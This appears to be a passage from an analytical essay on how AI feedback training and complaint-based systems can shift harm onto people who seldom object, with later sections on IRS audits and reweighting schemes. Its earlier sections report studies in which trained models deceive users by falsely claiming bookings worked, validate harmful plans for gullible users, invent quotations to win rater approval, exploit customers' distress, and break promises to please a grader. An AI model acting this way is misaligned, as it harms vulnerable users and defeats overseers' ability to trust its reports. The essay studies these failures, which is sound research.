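| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails | To claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
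| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Wants agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on keeping the inventory in order so that nobody would notice.

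At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which isn't realistic, so the researchers mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Some were "gameable", meaning they could give a harmful reply a good rating, and their background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The others gave better ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice.

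The model could learn to target gullible users even when the notes about them didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, the researchers replaced the description with a favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and learned it faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. In another version, where the two kinds of user were hard to tell apart by their first message, the model had difficulty with one-turn conversations but not with two-turn ones.

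Standard tests would have missed most of this. The trained models scored about the same as the original on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When 2 percent of users were gameable, the scores didn't differ at all. Such tests use general questions, but these models behaved badly only with a few people.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, although it improved test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped claiming false successes and began steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

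The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, and no real person took part. The researchers also built in some of the results. In the advice setting, for example, simulated users who did the harmful thing had a good time and rated the chatbot more highly afterward. Williams and colleagues reply that training can go wrong even if very few real users give such ratings. That's a fair point, but they didn't measure how many users do. They also note that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can't single out individual raters in this way.

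### Approval is different from silence

The users whom the model encouraged to gamble gave its harmful answers high ratings, which raised its score. A user who never rated anything would have had no effect on this training. The model could gain from harming that user only if doing so improved someone else's rating. That couldn't happen in the therapy setting, because telling one smoker to keep smoking doesn't improve the advice another user gets.

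The experiment therefore supports one premise of the argument about complaints, that an optimizer can find differences between people by trial and error. The favorite-color result is especially strong support because no developer would think to check for it. But the experiment doesn't show that a model will relieve one group by harming another.

Some harm did spread to other users in one version of the experiment, where both kinds of user started with identical messages and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. After training, 75 percent of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20 percent of its conversations with the others, who were harmed because of the ratings gameable users gave. Williams and colleagues expect such figures to depend on the proportion of gameable users. Varying that proportion would have produced something like a cross-effect,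 but they didn't report doing so in this experiment. This was a spillover and not a shift, because nobody benefited from the model's mistakes.

Later work suggests that larger, newer models also treat people differently according to what they disclose, at least when a company gives them a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then told it to promote the other. In one conversation, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without instructions to promote either option, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher because money was tight.

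Fourteen of the models followed such instructions, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble to do it. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's option in at most about 2 percent of replies. Among the nine open models, saying that money was tight rather than not an issue raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points. Anxiety raised it by 6.7 points compared with feeling calm. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to fared no worse on this measure than those who mentioned friends and family. If that result holds up, these models don't exploit the lack of an advocate in itself.

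In the airline case, a loss did move from one party to another, since the company kept $270 that the customer gave up. But this happened because the operator had asked for it. The researchers prompted the models and didn't train them on feedback, so the study shows what the models can do with a disclosure but doesn't show whether ratings would teach them to do it.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case from a deployed product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its reward signals. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

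OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, combined to cause the sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal that had held it in check. User ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included memory and fresher data, so the ratings probably contributed but have not been shown to be the sole cause.

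Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The company was therefore checking the model with much the same kind of approval that had helped train it, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to pass.

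OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognized the problem by Sunday and began withdrawing it on Monday. It then added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behavioral problems block a launch. OpenAI probably responded quickly partly because the change was so widespread. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, average ratings and early impressions would have shown much less. They would have shown even less about harm to the target of a user's anger, who wouldn't be rating the conversation. OpenAI's account gives no figures on such people.

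### Answers that look better than they are

The booking assistant that falsely claimed success is an example of concealment. Users gave it better ratings because they couldn't see that the tool had failed. Two studies from 2024 examined whether ordinary RLHF with paid raters could have a similar effect.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about a long story and argue for the answer, and to write computer programs. They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

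Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, although the answers were hardly any more accurate. Approval of programs rose by 14.3 percentage points. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often, with the rate rising from 41 to 65 percent in one version of the story task. The trained models invented quotations to support wrong answers, and wrote programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

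These results look less convincing now. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll (who also worked on the user-feedback experiments) examined the code. They found that the software had cut the stories so short that, in about 87 percent of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all. The main model couldn't learn to be right and wasn't penalized for being wrong, so it could only learn to sound more persuasive. In their own run of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98 percent of questions.

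Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the story task with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, instead of staying flat. When they cut the stories short again while keeping their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the programming task, where the software had also cut off roughly a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, though the original paper doesn't mention this.

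The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but decent evidence about what happens when a reward model can't check the facts. In the corrected version, the model had an easy way to earn reward honestly and used it, like the Chinese plants that only had to switch on equipment they already owned.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system does. Suppose s is everything that really happened, o(s) is the part a rater can see, and G is how good the result is. The rater has to guess the rest. If B is the probability that the rater gives to each possible story s′ after seeing o(s), then the result appears to be worth:

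G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

Standard training raises G_obs, the apparent value, and ignores G.

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the user sees the error, and −6 if the assistant hides it, because the user then doesn't know to fix it. Leaving the computer alone is worth 0. A rater who sees a blank screen might think there is a 90 percent chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10 percent chance that it hid a failure, so the blank screen appears to be worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding the error therefore raises the apparent value from −5 to −0.6 while lowering the actual value from −5 to −6.

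Lang and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They assume that what the rater sees depends in a fixed way on what happened, and compare the behavior that looks best to raters with the behavior that really is best. If the behavior that looks best is actually worse, it must make raters overestimate the results more, accept worse results to keep raters from underestimating them, or both. An example of the second is overwhelming the user with needless detail.

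Developers can sometimes correct for this if they know what raters believe about the things they can't see. In other cases, even unlimited ratings leave it unclear what the raters want. The problem would disappear if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaves, but raters who knew that would have little need to watch it.

The theorem easily extends to harm to other people, though it doesn't mention it. If a rater assumes that every version of a dismissal letter would hurt the employee equally, that harm can't affect which version the rater picks. A crueler letter that pleases the manager slightly more will score higher, even though the model hasn't hidden anything. This would shift harm, because the manager benefits while the employee is hurt more.

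### Prejudice that raters rarely see

Raters can object to an insult when they read one, but they have a much harder time noticing that a model would suggest a worse job for someone because of how that person writes.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from research on human prejudice. They gave 12 language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked what the writers were like. In half of the study, the paired texts had the same meaning. They also asked the models directly about African Americans.

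GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the two kinds of model in the study trained on human feedback. The traits they most associated with African Americans were all positive, but those they most associated with writers of African American English were all negative. Across all the models, writers of the dialect were matched with less prestigious jobs, and hypothetical murder defendants who used it were more likely to be sentenced to death.

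Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training hid the prejudice without reducing it. If so, the training concealed harm rather than shifting it, since there's no sign that it made anyone else better off at these writers' expense. The models are also old, and an employer today would use a quite different one.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested housing-related judgments and found hidden prejudice against African American English and Nigerian varieties of English. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that bias against writers of African American English grew when the prompt named the dialect. Extra training reduced this bias for some traits when the model judged one text at a time, but did not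 do so consistently when it compared two texts directly. This matters for any employer who asks a model to rank applicants against each other.

### Siding with the grader

Developers hope that a model trained on imperfect feedback will learn what they meant to reward. It could instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

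Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies each of several versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, while the other's implied the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

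| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers also ran 14 coding tests on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. On average, later versions sided with the grader over users or developers more than earlier versions did, though the trend varied between tests. Their choices changed little when the disagreement didn't involve the grader.

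Whether a model has learned to avoid harming people in general or to follow the grader could matter a great deal for people whose harm the ratings miss, since only the first would give it a reason to protect them.

But the experiment didn't test this. The honesty test used an automated grader instead of people, and it rewarded finished work. None of the tests described a victim outside the conversation. Safety training may also weaken the tendency before a model reaches the public. The researchers doubt that it will be enough, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will also score well during safety training.

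### When silence counts as success

A tax agency can afford only a limited number of audits, so it has to choose who bears the burden. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses statistical models to help make that choice. The IRS isn't trying to minimize complaints, so the comparison with complaint signals is an analogy, but researchers have changed the goal of such a model and seen who gets selected instead.

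Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. The IRS had picked these taxpayers at random, so the data showed who underpaid, not just who got caught. Both the chance of underpaying and the average amount underpaid rose with income. Yet in those years the IRS audited people with incomes of roughly $7,000 to $26,000 at higher rates than most people who earned more.

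Cost helps explain this. The IRS audits many low-income people by letter, usually about a tax credit, while high earners more often get a visit from an examiner. The researchers estimate that auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind of audit. They simulated an agency with $125 million to spend that always picked the audits with the best return per dollar. It audited low-income people almost exclusively, even when its model predicted the amount each person owed.

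These audits cost the IRS even less when people don't answer. If a taxpayer doesn't reply to the letter, the IRS treats this as an admission and keeps or recovers the money. Black and colleagues cite a study of mail audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. In up to 75 percent of these audits, the IRS ruled against the taxpayer because the letter was returned undelivered, nobody replied, or the reply was inadequate. Some had surely claimed too much, but others may have moved house or failed to understand the letter. Their silence adds to the agency's measured success, whereas silence in the truck example only fails to add to the count of complaints.

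An official could defend the policy as effective. In the simulation, choosing audits by return per dollar brought in about $21 billion, while spending the same budget on the people predicted to owe most brought in about $2 billion. That is a serious argument for an agency with little money. But the calculation leaves out the harm to the person audited, who may wait months for a refund that would have paid the rent. The audits are also cheap partly because the IRS chose to conduct them by letter and to count silence as guilt.

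It is less clear whether audits moved from rich people to poor people. The share of all taxpayers the IRS audited fell by half between 2010 and 2016, while the share for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8 percent to 2.2 percent. Audit rates fell most for high earners, but this doesn't show that low earners were audited more than before, so it looks more like neglect than a shift of audits onto poor people.

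Elzayn, Smith and colleagues later made a cleaner comparison in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024) by holding the number of audits fixed. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it doesn't record race. They give a range because they inferred race from names and neighborhoods. The gap was nearly as large among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, so it didn't arise merely because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often.

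They then simulated different goals for the selection software. When the goal was to find people who had claimed too much in credits, as in the IRS's main program, the software selected Black claimants at higher rates than others. When the goal was to find the most unpaid tax of any kind, it selected them at lower rates. The people who owed most were often business owners who had hidden so much income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black. Auditing them would have found more unpaid tax, but each audit would have cost more.

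Changing only the goal, with the same taxpayers and the same number of audits, moved the burden from one racial group to another, even though neither goal mentioned race. This is good evidence that software can allocate harm unequally without anyone wanting it to. Here too, though, the researchers changed what counted as success, not how often anyone objected.

The IRS (2023) told Congress in a letter that its own work had confirmed the general findings. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the agency, found that the IRS had sharply cut these audits, introduced a new scoring model, and begun work on two others. One of these looks for larger errors in business expenses, as the Stanford-led research suggested. The IRS had not yet set a measurable goal for reducing the racial gap.

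### An experiment that would measure the cross-effect

None of these studies measured whether a trained system shifts harm from people who complain onto people who don't. The feedback experiments had no harm that a model could move from one person to another, and the audit studies had no complaints. An experiment with both wouldn't be difficult or expensive.

Researchers could train a language model to send 12 trucks a night through two simulated districts, A and B, and reward it only for reducing complaints. As in the earlier model, the harm in each district would be the square of its number of trucks. The researchers would set the reporting rates and know the true harm, but the model would see only the complaints. B's reporting rate would be 0.1 in every training run, while A's would be 0.1 in half the runs and 0.3 in the other half.

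Starting with equal rates would leave plenty of harm to shift. The researchers could also let the model take trucks off the road for a penalty, which would test whether cheap ways of reducing harm protect the quiet district. If the model finds the lowest possible total of complaints and penalties, the results should be:

| Penalty for removing a truck | Trucks in B if A's rate is 0.1 | Trucks in B if A's rate is 0.3 | Harm in B |
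|---|---|---|---|
| 1 complaint | 5 | 5 | Stays at 25 |
| 1.5 complaints | 6 | 7.5 | Rises from 36 to about 56 |
| Removal not allowed | 6 | 9 | Rises from 36 to 81 |

The cross-effect, shown in the last column, should be zero when removing trucks is cheap and large when it's impossible. If B's harm never rose, even with removal forbidden, either the model didn't search enough or something from its earlier training prevented the shift. Testing the model repeatedly during training would help tell these apart, since even a slow search should move in the predicted direction.

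Before it is trained on complaints, the model might already send more trucks through a district that sounds poor, because its pretraining text describes many real cities. To keep this bias from skewing the results, the researchers could give the districts arbitrary marks, such as a favorite color, and swap them between runs. They could also let the model write notices to residents. If complaints then fell by more than the harm did, the model would have learned to discourage or mislead people as well.

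A second version could use real people and a small real burden. Suppose a system divides an hour of dull data entry between two groups of paid volunteers. One group can complain with a single click, while the other has to fill in a three-page form. The system learns from complaints over many rounds, and in some rounds the researchers make complaining easier for the first group only. If the second group then gets more of the work, the system is shifting harm. Because the researchers would assign people to the groups at random, nobody could attribute the result to the quieter group minding the work less.

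## Reweighting the signal

In the truck example, district B gets too many trucks because people report half of the harm in A but only a tenth of the harm in B. A city that knows both rates can correct for this by dividing each district's complaints by its reporting rate. A complaint from A then counts as two and a complaint from B as ten, so each district's total becomes an estimate of the harm there.

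An advocacy weight is a multiplier on a group's complaints, meant to offset the group's lower chance of being heard. The term has no established use in research on complaints or AI training, so this definition is new. Survey researchers have long used the same calculation, called inverse-probability weighting. If a pollster interviews one in 100 New Yorkers and one in 1,000 Alaskans, each New Yorker's answer should count 100 times and each Alaskan's 1,000 times. This is because a weight indicates how many people in the population a respondent represents, as Tufts University's *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* explains. Pew Research Center's *Confronting 2016 and 2020 Polling Limitations* describes giving each survey panel member a starting weight that reflects their chance of being selected.

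Pollsters know those chances because they set them, but a city has to estimate reporting rates from duplicate reports, building records or inspections. Complaints are more like a poll in which most people refuse to answer. Caughey, Berinsky and colleagues (2020) warn that corrections for nonresponse depend on assumptions that researchers can't fully test.

One such assumption is that the people who respond resemble the rest of their group. *Advanced Topics in Weighting* describes a sample that has too few short people, and the ones it has are unusually athletic. Giving them more weight corrects the sample's height but makes it even less like the population in athletic ability. Similarly, the callers in B may mostly be people with secure leases and good English. If they live on the main avenue and the month-to-month tenants live near the loading docks, multiplying B's complaints may reduce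 noise only on the avenue.

### How accurate the weight has to be

Only the ratio between the two weights affects how the software divides the trucks, so the city can leave A's complaints unweighted and multiply B's by five. The table shows the result for several values of B's weight when harm in each district is the square of its number of trucks.

| Weight on B's complaints | Trucks in A | Trucks in B | True harm |
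|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 2 | 10 | 104 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 8 | 80 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 72 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 80 |
| 25 | 10 | 2 | 104 |

A weight of 2.5 is half the right size, but it removes three-quarters of the excess harm. A weight of 10 overcorrects and moves harm onto A, though total harm is still well below its level without weighting. Even a rough estimate of the reporting rates can therefore reduce harm substantially.

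This is no longer true if harm is proportional to the number of trucks. With a weight of 4.9, the software sends all 12 trucks to B, and with a weight of 5.1 it sends all 12 to A. At exactly 5, every division produces the same weighted total, so an even split scores no better than any other. No estimate of a reporting rate, however precise, would make the software reliably divide the trucks evenly.

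Weights also go out of date. If an app raises A's reporting rate from 0.5 to 0.9 and the city keeps a weight of 5, B's burden rises from 6 trucks to 7.7. If the city notices the change and raises the weight to 9, both districts stay at 6 trucks and the cross-effect is zero. If the city instead persuades B's residents to report twice as often but keeps the weight at 5, B's burden drops to 4 trucks and A's rises to 8.

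Reweighting can help B without hurting A. When the city could pay to remove trucks, and the software counted each removal as equal to one complaint, the unweighted software left one truck in A and five in B. A weight of 5 made it remove four more from B, which left one in each district, although the city had to pay for the extra removals.

No weight helps if B's reporting rate is zero, and a very low rate is nearly as bad. Suppose B suffers 100 units of harm a night and its reporting rate is 0.01. The city will receive an average of one complaint a night, which it would count as 100 units of harm. But if complaints arrive independently, none will come on about 37 percent of nights, and the city will estimate the harm at zero. On another 26 percent of nights, two or more will come, and the estimate will be at least 200. Averaging over several months solves this for a steady problem such as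 truck noise, but not for a chemical leak that happens once.

### Weighting complaints and training data

Something close to an advocacy weight appears in a proposal for New York's Department of Buildings. Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Queue*, use reinforcement learning to decide which complaints need urgent attention. Part of the system's reward is a penalty for treating richer and poorer areas differently:

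penalty = | E_high / N_high − E_low / N_low |

Here E is the number of complaints the system correctly escalates in each kind of area, and N is the estimated number of real problems there (complaints divided by the reporting rate). Adding a fairness term brought income groups close to equal treatment, but the system handled about 4 to 7 percent fewer complaints.

That is a modest loss, but an advocacy weight may not have caused it. The paper presents the reporting-rate correction as part of its method but later calls it the most important extension for future work, so the results may not include it. The formula for estimating the rate also seems to be inverted. It subtracts the share of duplicate complaints from one, so a neighborhood with 80 duplicates among 100 complaints gets a rate of 0.2, and the system estimates that it has 500 problems. But frequent duplicates suggest that people report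 readily, as in Liu and colleagues' work on fallen trees, and these 100 complaints describe only about 20 different problems.

Weights can also shift harm without a visible loss of performance. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated software that predicts who has a condition such as an illness. It tested a common scheme that ignores reporting rates and weights the training examples so that the condition appears equally common in every group. When a minority group really had the condition more often, the scheme made the software miss 6 percentage points more of that group's cases, or about 82 more people per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from serving this group worse. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the harm.

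The same scheme may help a group whose cases are missing from the records, for example because doctors screen its members less often. A developer therefore has to know why the groups' numbers differ before choosing weights, just as the city has to know whether a district with few calls has few problems or has residents who don't report them.

Developers can apply a weight during training, or train on the raw data and adjust the predictions afterward. In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), adjusting afterward did an average of 6.9 percent better on the weighted measure itself across five training runs. With this method, the city would predict calls from the raw records and then multiply the prediction for B by five. It could also easily change the weight when reporting rates change.

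### Helping whichever group is worst off

Another approach is to help the group that is currently doing worst. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this for language models in 2024 under the name MaxMin-RLHF. Their method fits a separate reward model to each group's ratings, then trains the main model to maximize the lowest group score:

maximize over models: min over groups u of (average of r_u)

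Here r_u is the score that group u's reward model gives to an answer. The full version also penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point.

In the truck example, the rule would minimize the harm in whichever district has more of it. If the city knows the true harm, each district gets six trucks, even when harm is proportional to the number of trucks. Small errors in the weight also matter much less. A weight of 4.9 now gives B 6.1 trucks instead of all 12.

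But the rule still needs a good measure of who is worst off. With six trucks in each district, A produces 18 complaints and B produces 3.6, so a city that relied on raw complaints would conclude that A was suffering more. It would move trucks to B until both districts complained equally, which happens when B has 8.3 trucks. This is better than the ten that B gets when the city minimizes total complaints, but it's still far from even.

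The rule also works poorly when the worst-off group is rare in the data, which is usually true of people who seldom give feedback. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated an experiment on writing movie reviews in which a simulated majority preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred short ones. The minority's results got worse as its share of the ratings shrank. MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20 percent before the two groups did about equally well.

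A group's reward model learns only from that group's ratings. Under the paper's assumptions, the bound on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so a group that supplies 100 of 10,000 ratings has an error bound about ten times as large as one based on all 10,000. Training may then push the main model strongly toward an inaccurate estimate of that group's preferences.

SharedRep-RLHF assumes that different groups' preferences have something in common. One part of the reward model learns from everyone's ratings which features of an answer matter, and each group's own ratings determine only how much that group cares about each one. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on small language models. In a new version of the review task, the minority mostly wanted positive reviews, while the majority wanted short ones. In a math task, the minority mostly wanted explanations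 that use guiding questions, while the majority mostly wanted brief answers. The table shows the minority's average score.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

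Perfect knowledge of what each group wanted would have given the minority scores of 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on math. Sharing information helped at every level on reviews. On math, it was especially useful when the minority was small, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15 and 20 percent. The preferences were simulated, so real groups may have less in common. Sharing information can't help a group that supplies no ratings, because there would be no evidence of how much it cares about each feature.

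### Weights that adjust during training

A rule that looks only at the worst-off group ignores everyone else's feedback until another group falls behind. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, instead give every group some weight and adjust the weights as training proceeds. They keep a running average h of how well the model has matched each group's views, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each round, the old average counts for 80 percent and the new score for 20 percent. A group's weight is then proportional to:

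exp((1 − h) / 0.1)

If one group averages 0.8 and another 0.7, the lower-scoring group gets about 73 percent of the weight. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, the method returns to a simple average.

Srewa and colleagues tested three small models on survey questions from several countries and from demographic groups in the United States. Their method improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28 percent compared with simple averaging. In most tests it also produced better overall scores than a method based only on the worst-off group. One exception was an American task on which the smallest model averaged 0.78 with their method and 0.82 with the one based only on the worst-off group.

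In these tests, another model predicted what each group would say, so no group was silent. The method would be less useful in a city that judged each district's situation by its complaints. If the districts started from an even split, district A would seem to be behind because it complains more, and the method would give A the extra weight. Adaptive weights save developers from choosing the weights by hand, but only if the developers can measure how well each group is doing.

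### Limits on harm

A city could also set a limit on how much harm any district may suffer, then minimize complaints within that limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues work out the equivalent for AI training. In their version, designers choose the model that does the most good overall without letting anyone fall below a set level:

maximize Σ w_n × U_n, subject to U_n ≥ b_n for every person n

U_n is how much person n gains or loses compared with random answers, w_n is that person's weight in the total, and b_n is the lowest U_n the designers will allow. If b_n is zero for everyone, nobody may do worse than they would with random answers.

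They prove that a solution to this problem also solves an ordinary weighted problem with no limits:

maximize Σ (w_n + η_n) × U_n

The extra weight η_n is never negative, and it can be positive only for people whose limit is binding, meaning that they end up exactly at the lowest level allowed. The limits therefore determine how much extra weight each person needs.

Suppose the city minimizes raw complaints but allows at most seven trucks in B. Without the limit, the software would send ten trucks to B, so it sends seven there and five to A. Total harm is 74, close to the minimum of 72. At that point, shifting slightly more traffic to B would prevent 5 complaints per truck in A and add 1.4 per truck in B. Weighting B's complaints by about 3.6 would make these rates equal and so produce the same division without a limit.

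The fixed weight and the limit stop being equivalent when reporting rates change. If A's rate rises to 0.9, a fixed weight of 3.6 lets B's burden rise to about 8.6 trucks, while the limit keeps it at seven. The cross-effect is zero under the limit because the extra weight it implies rises automatically, bringing the total weight to about 6.4. The limit also works when harm is proportional to the number of trucks, and even when nobody in B ever phones.

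This protection depends on counting trucks or measuring noise. A limit of 12 complaints per district wouldn't protect B, which produces only ten complaints with ten trucks. The limit would also rule out an even split, because A produces 18 complaints with six trucks.

Someone also has to choose the limit. If neither district may have more than six trucks, the city must split them evenly, so the strictest limit that everyone can meet gives the same result as helping the worst-off group. If neither may have more than five, the city must remove trucks to comply. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting limits gives power to whoever sets them, but point out that ordinary RLHF already distributes harm through the choice of raters.

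### When protecting a few people costs everyone else

Ordinary pooling left some of the 2,387 Community Alignment annotators worse off than random answers would have. Adding harm limits kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but it also lowered the average benefit, and stricter limits lowered it more. Wojtowicz and colleagues traced almost all of this loss to a small number of people whose limits were binding. Including those people made the result worse for everyone else. These results are calculations from each annotator's estimated preferences, so they don't show how a retrained chatbot would behave.

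Limiting how much any one person can lose can greatly reduce the total benefit. Suppose 99 people each gain 1 point from answer A compared with answer B, and one person loses 5. If the model always chooses A, each of the 99 gains half a point compared with a coin toss, while the other person loses 2.5. If nobody may do worse than with a coin toss, the model has to choose A exactly half the time, so nobody gains anything and the total benefit falls from 47 points to zero. A looser limit, which lets a person lose half a point, would allow the model to choose A 60 percent of the time, and each of the 99 would gain 0.1.

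A model should usually have to give up fewer points when it answers many questions, because it can make up for the loss on other questions that matter to this person but hardly to anyone else. Whether the loss of points is acceptable also depends on the harm. Giving up 47 points seems excessive to spare someone a tone they dislike, but much more reasonable if answer A would reveal where that person lives to a violent former partner.

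One of the two alternatives that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe lets a person's permitted loss grow with the average gain. If the designers set the ratio at two, a person may lose at most 2 points when the average gain is 1 point. In the example, always choosing A produces an average gain of 0.47 and a loss of 2.5 for one person, so this rule would forbid it.

The other alternative limits how much worse off any one participant's preferences can make the others. When this limit binds, it reduces that participant's weight, whereas a harm limit would increase it. This could protect the public from an eccentric rater, but it could also take protection away from a victim if protecting them would leave the others much worse off.

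### Finding the groups

Reweighting feedback requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Bit by Bit's *Non-probability samples* explains that pollsters who adjust for a group's share of the population have to know each respondent's group and the size of every group. A city can often infer a caller's district from the address, but a thumbs-down on a chatbot may come with no information about the user's language, income or health, and many people would object to a company collecting that information.

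Groups can also be too broad. Suppose half of B's residents have secure leases and report 19 percent of the harm they suffer, while the other half have insecure leases and report 1 percent. The district's average is still 10 percent, so the city gives all of B's complaints the same weight, which corrects the difference between districts but leaves a larger one inside B. If the software can choose streets within B, and harm in each half grows with the square of its traffic, it will send 95 percent of B's trucks past the people with insecure leases.

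Developers can try to identify groups of raters from the feedback itself. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred short answers, 20 detailed and 20 technical. They sorted the feedback into three clusters without using the raters' group labels, then fitted a separate reward model to each. Compared with a single reward model, this raised average accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

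The result is encouraging, but the single reward model was a weak comparison, since guessing would have been right about half the time. The clusters only partly matched the true groups. Real raters would be harder to sort, because most don't fit neatly into three types. The method groups people by the feedback they give, so it can't find people who give none. It could also group two people together because they both like short answers, even if only one would be afraid to report a serious harm.

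*APPA* partly addresses the privacy problem by having each group keep its members' original answers and send the developer only scores for the model's outputs. The developer still needs an organization to run the scoring for each group, so people whom no organization represents would be left out.

### Exaggeration

When reports affect the result, people have a reason to exaggerate. If residents of A start filing every complaint twice, their effective reporting rate doubles to 1. With a fixed weight of 5, B's burden rises from six trucks to eight. Double filing stops working if the city notices and discounts A's complaints, but a city that updates its estimates once a year might take months to do so.

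AI training has the same weakness. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, labelers in ordinary RLHF benefit from exaggerating their preferences. An honest labeler who prefers answer A by 1 point would choose it about 73 percent of the time. Choosing it every time would push the model further toward A. If one of 100 equally weighted labelers did this, the chance of A on that question would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but a coordinated group could have a much larger effect.

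Harm limits can make exaggeration more rewarding. In the example with 100 people, the looser limit allows the model to choose A 60 percent of the time. If the one person who dislikes A claims to lose 50 points instead of 5, that drops to 51 percent. That person's true loss falls from 0.5 points to 0.05, and each other person's gain falls from 0.1 points to 0.01.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting what they want. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that designers can make a rule strategyproof by counting only which answer each person prefers, not how strongly. As long as extra support for an answer never makes it less likely, a false vote can't help the person who casts it. One such rule answers each question as a randomly chosen person would.

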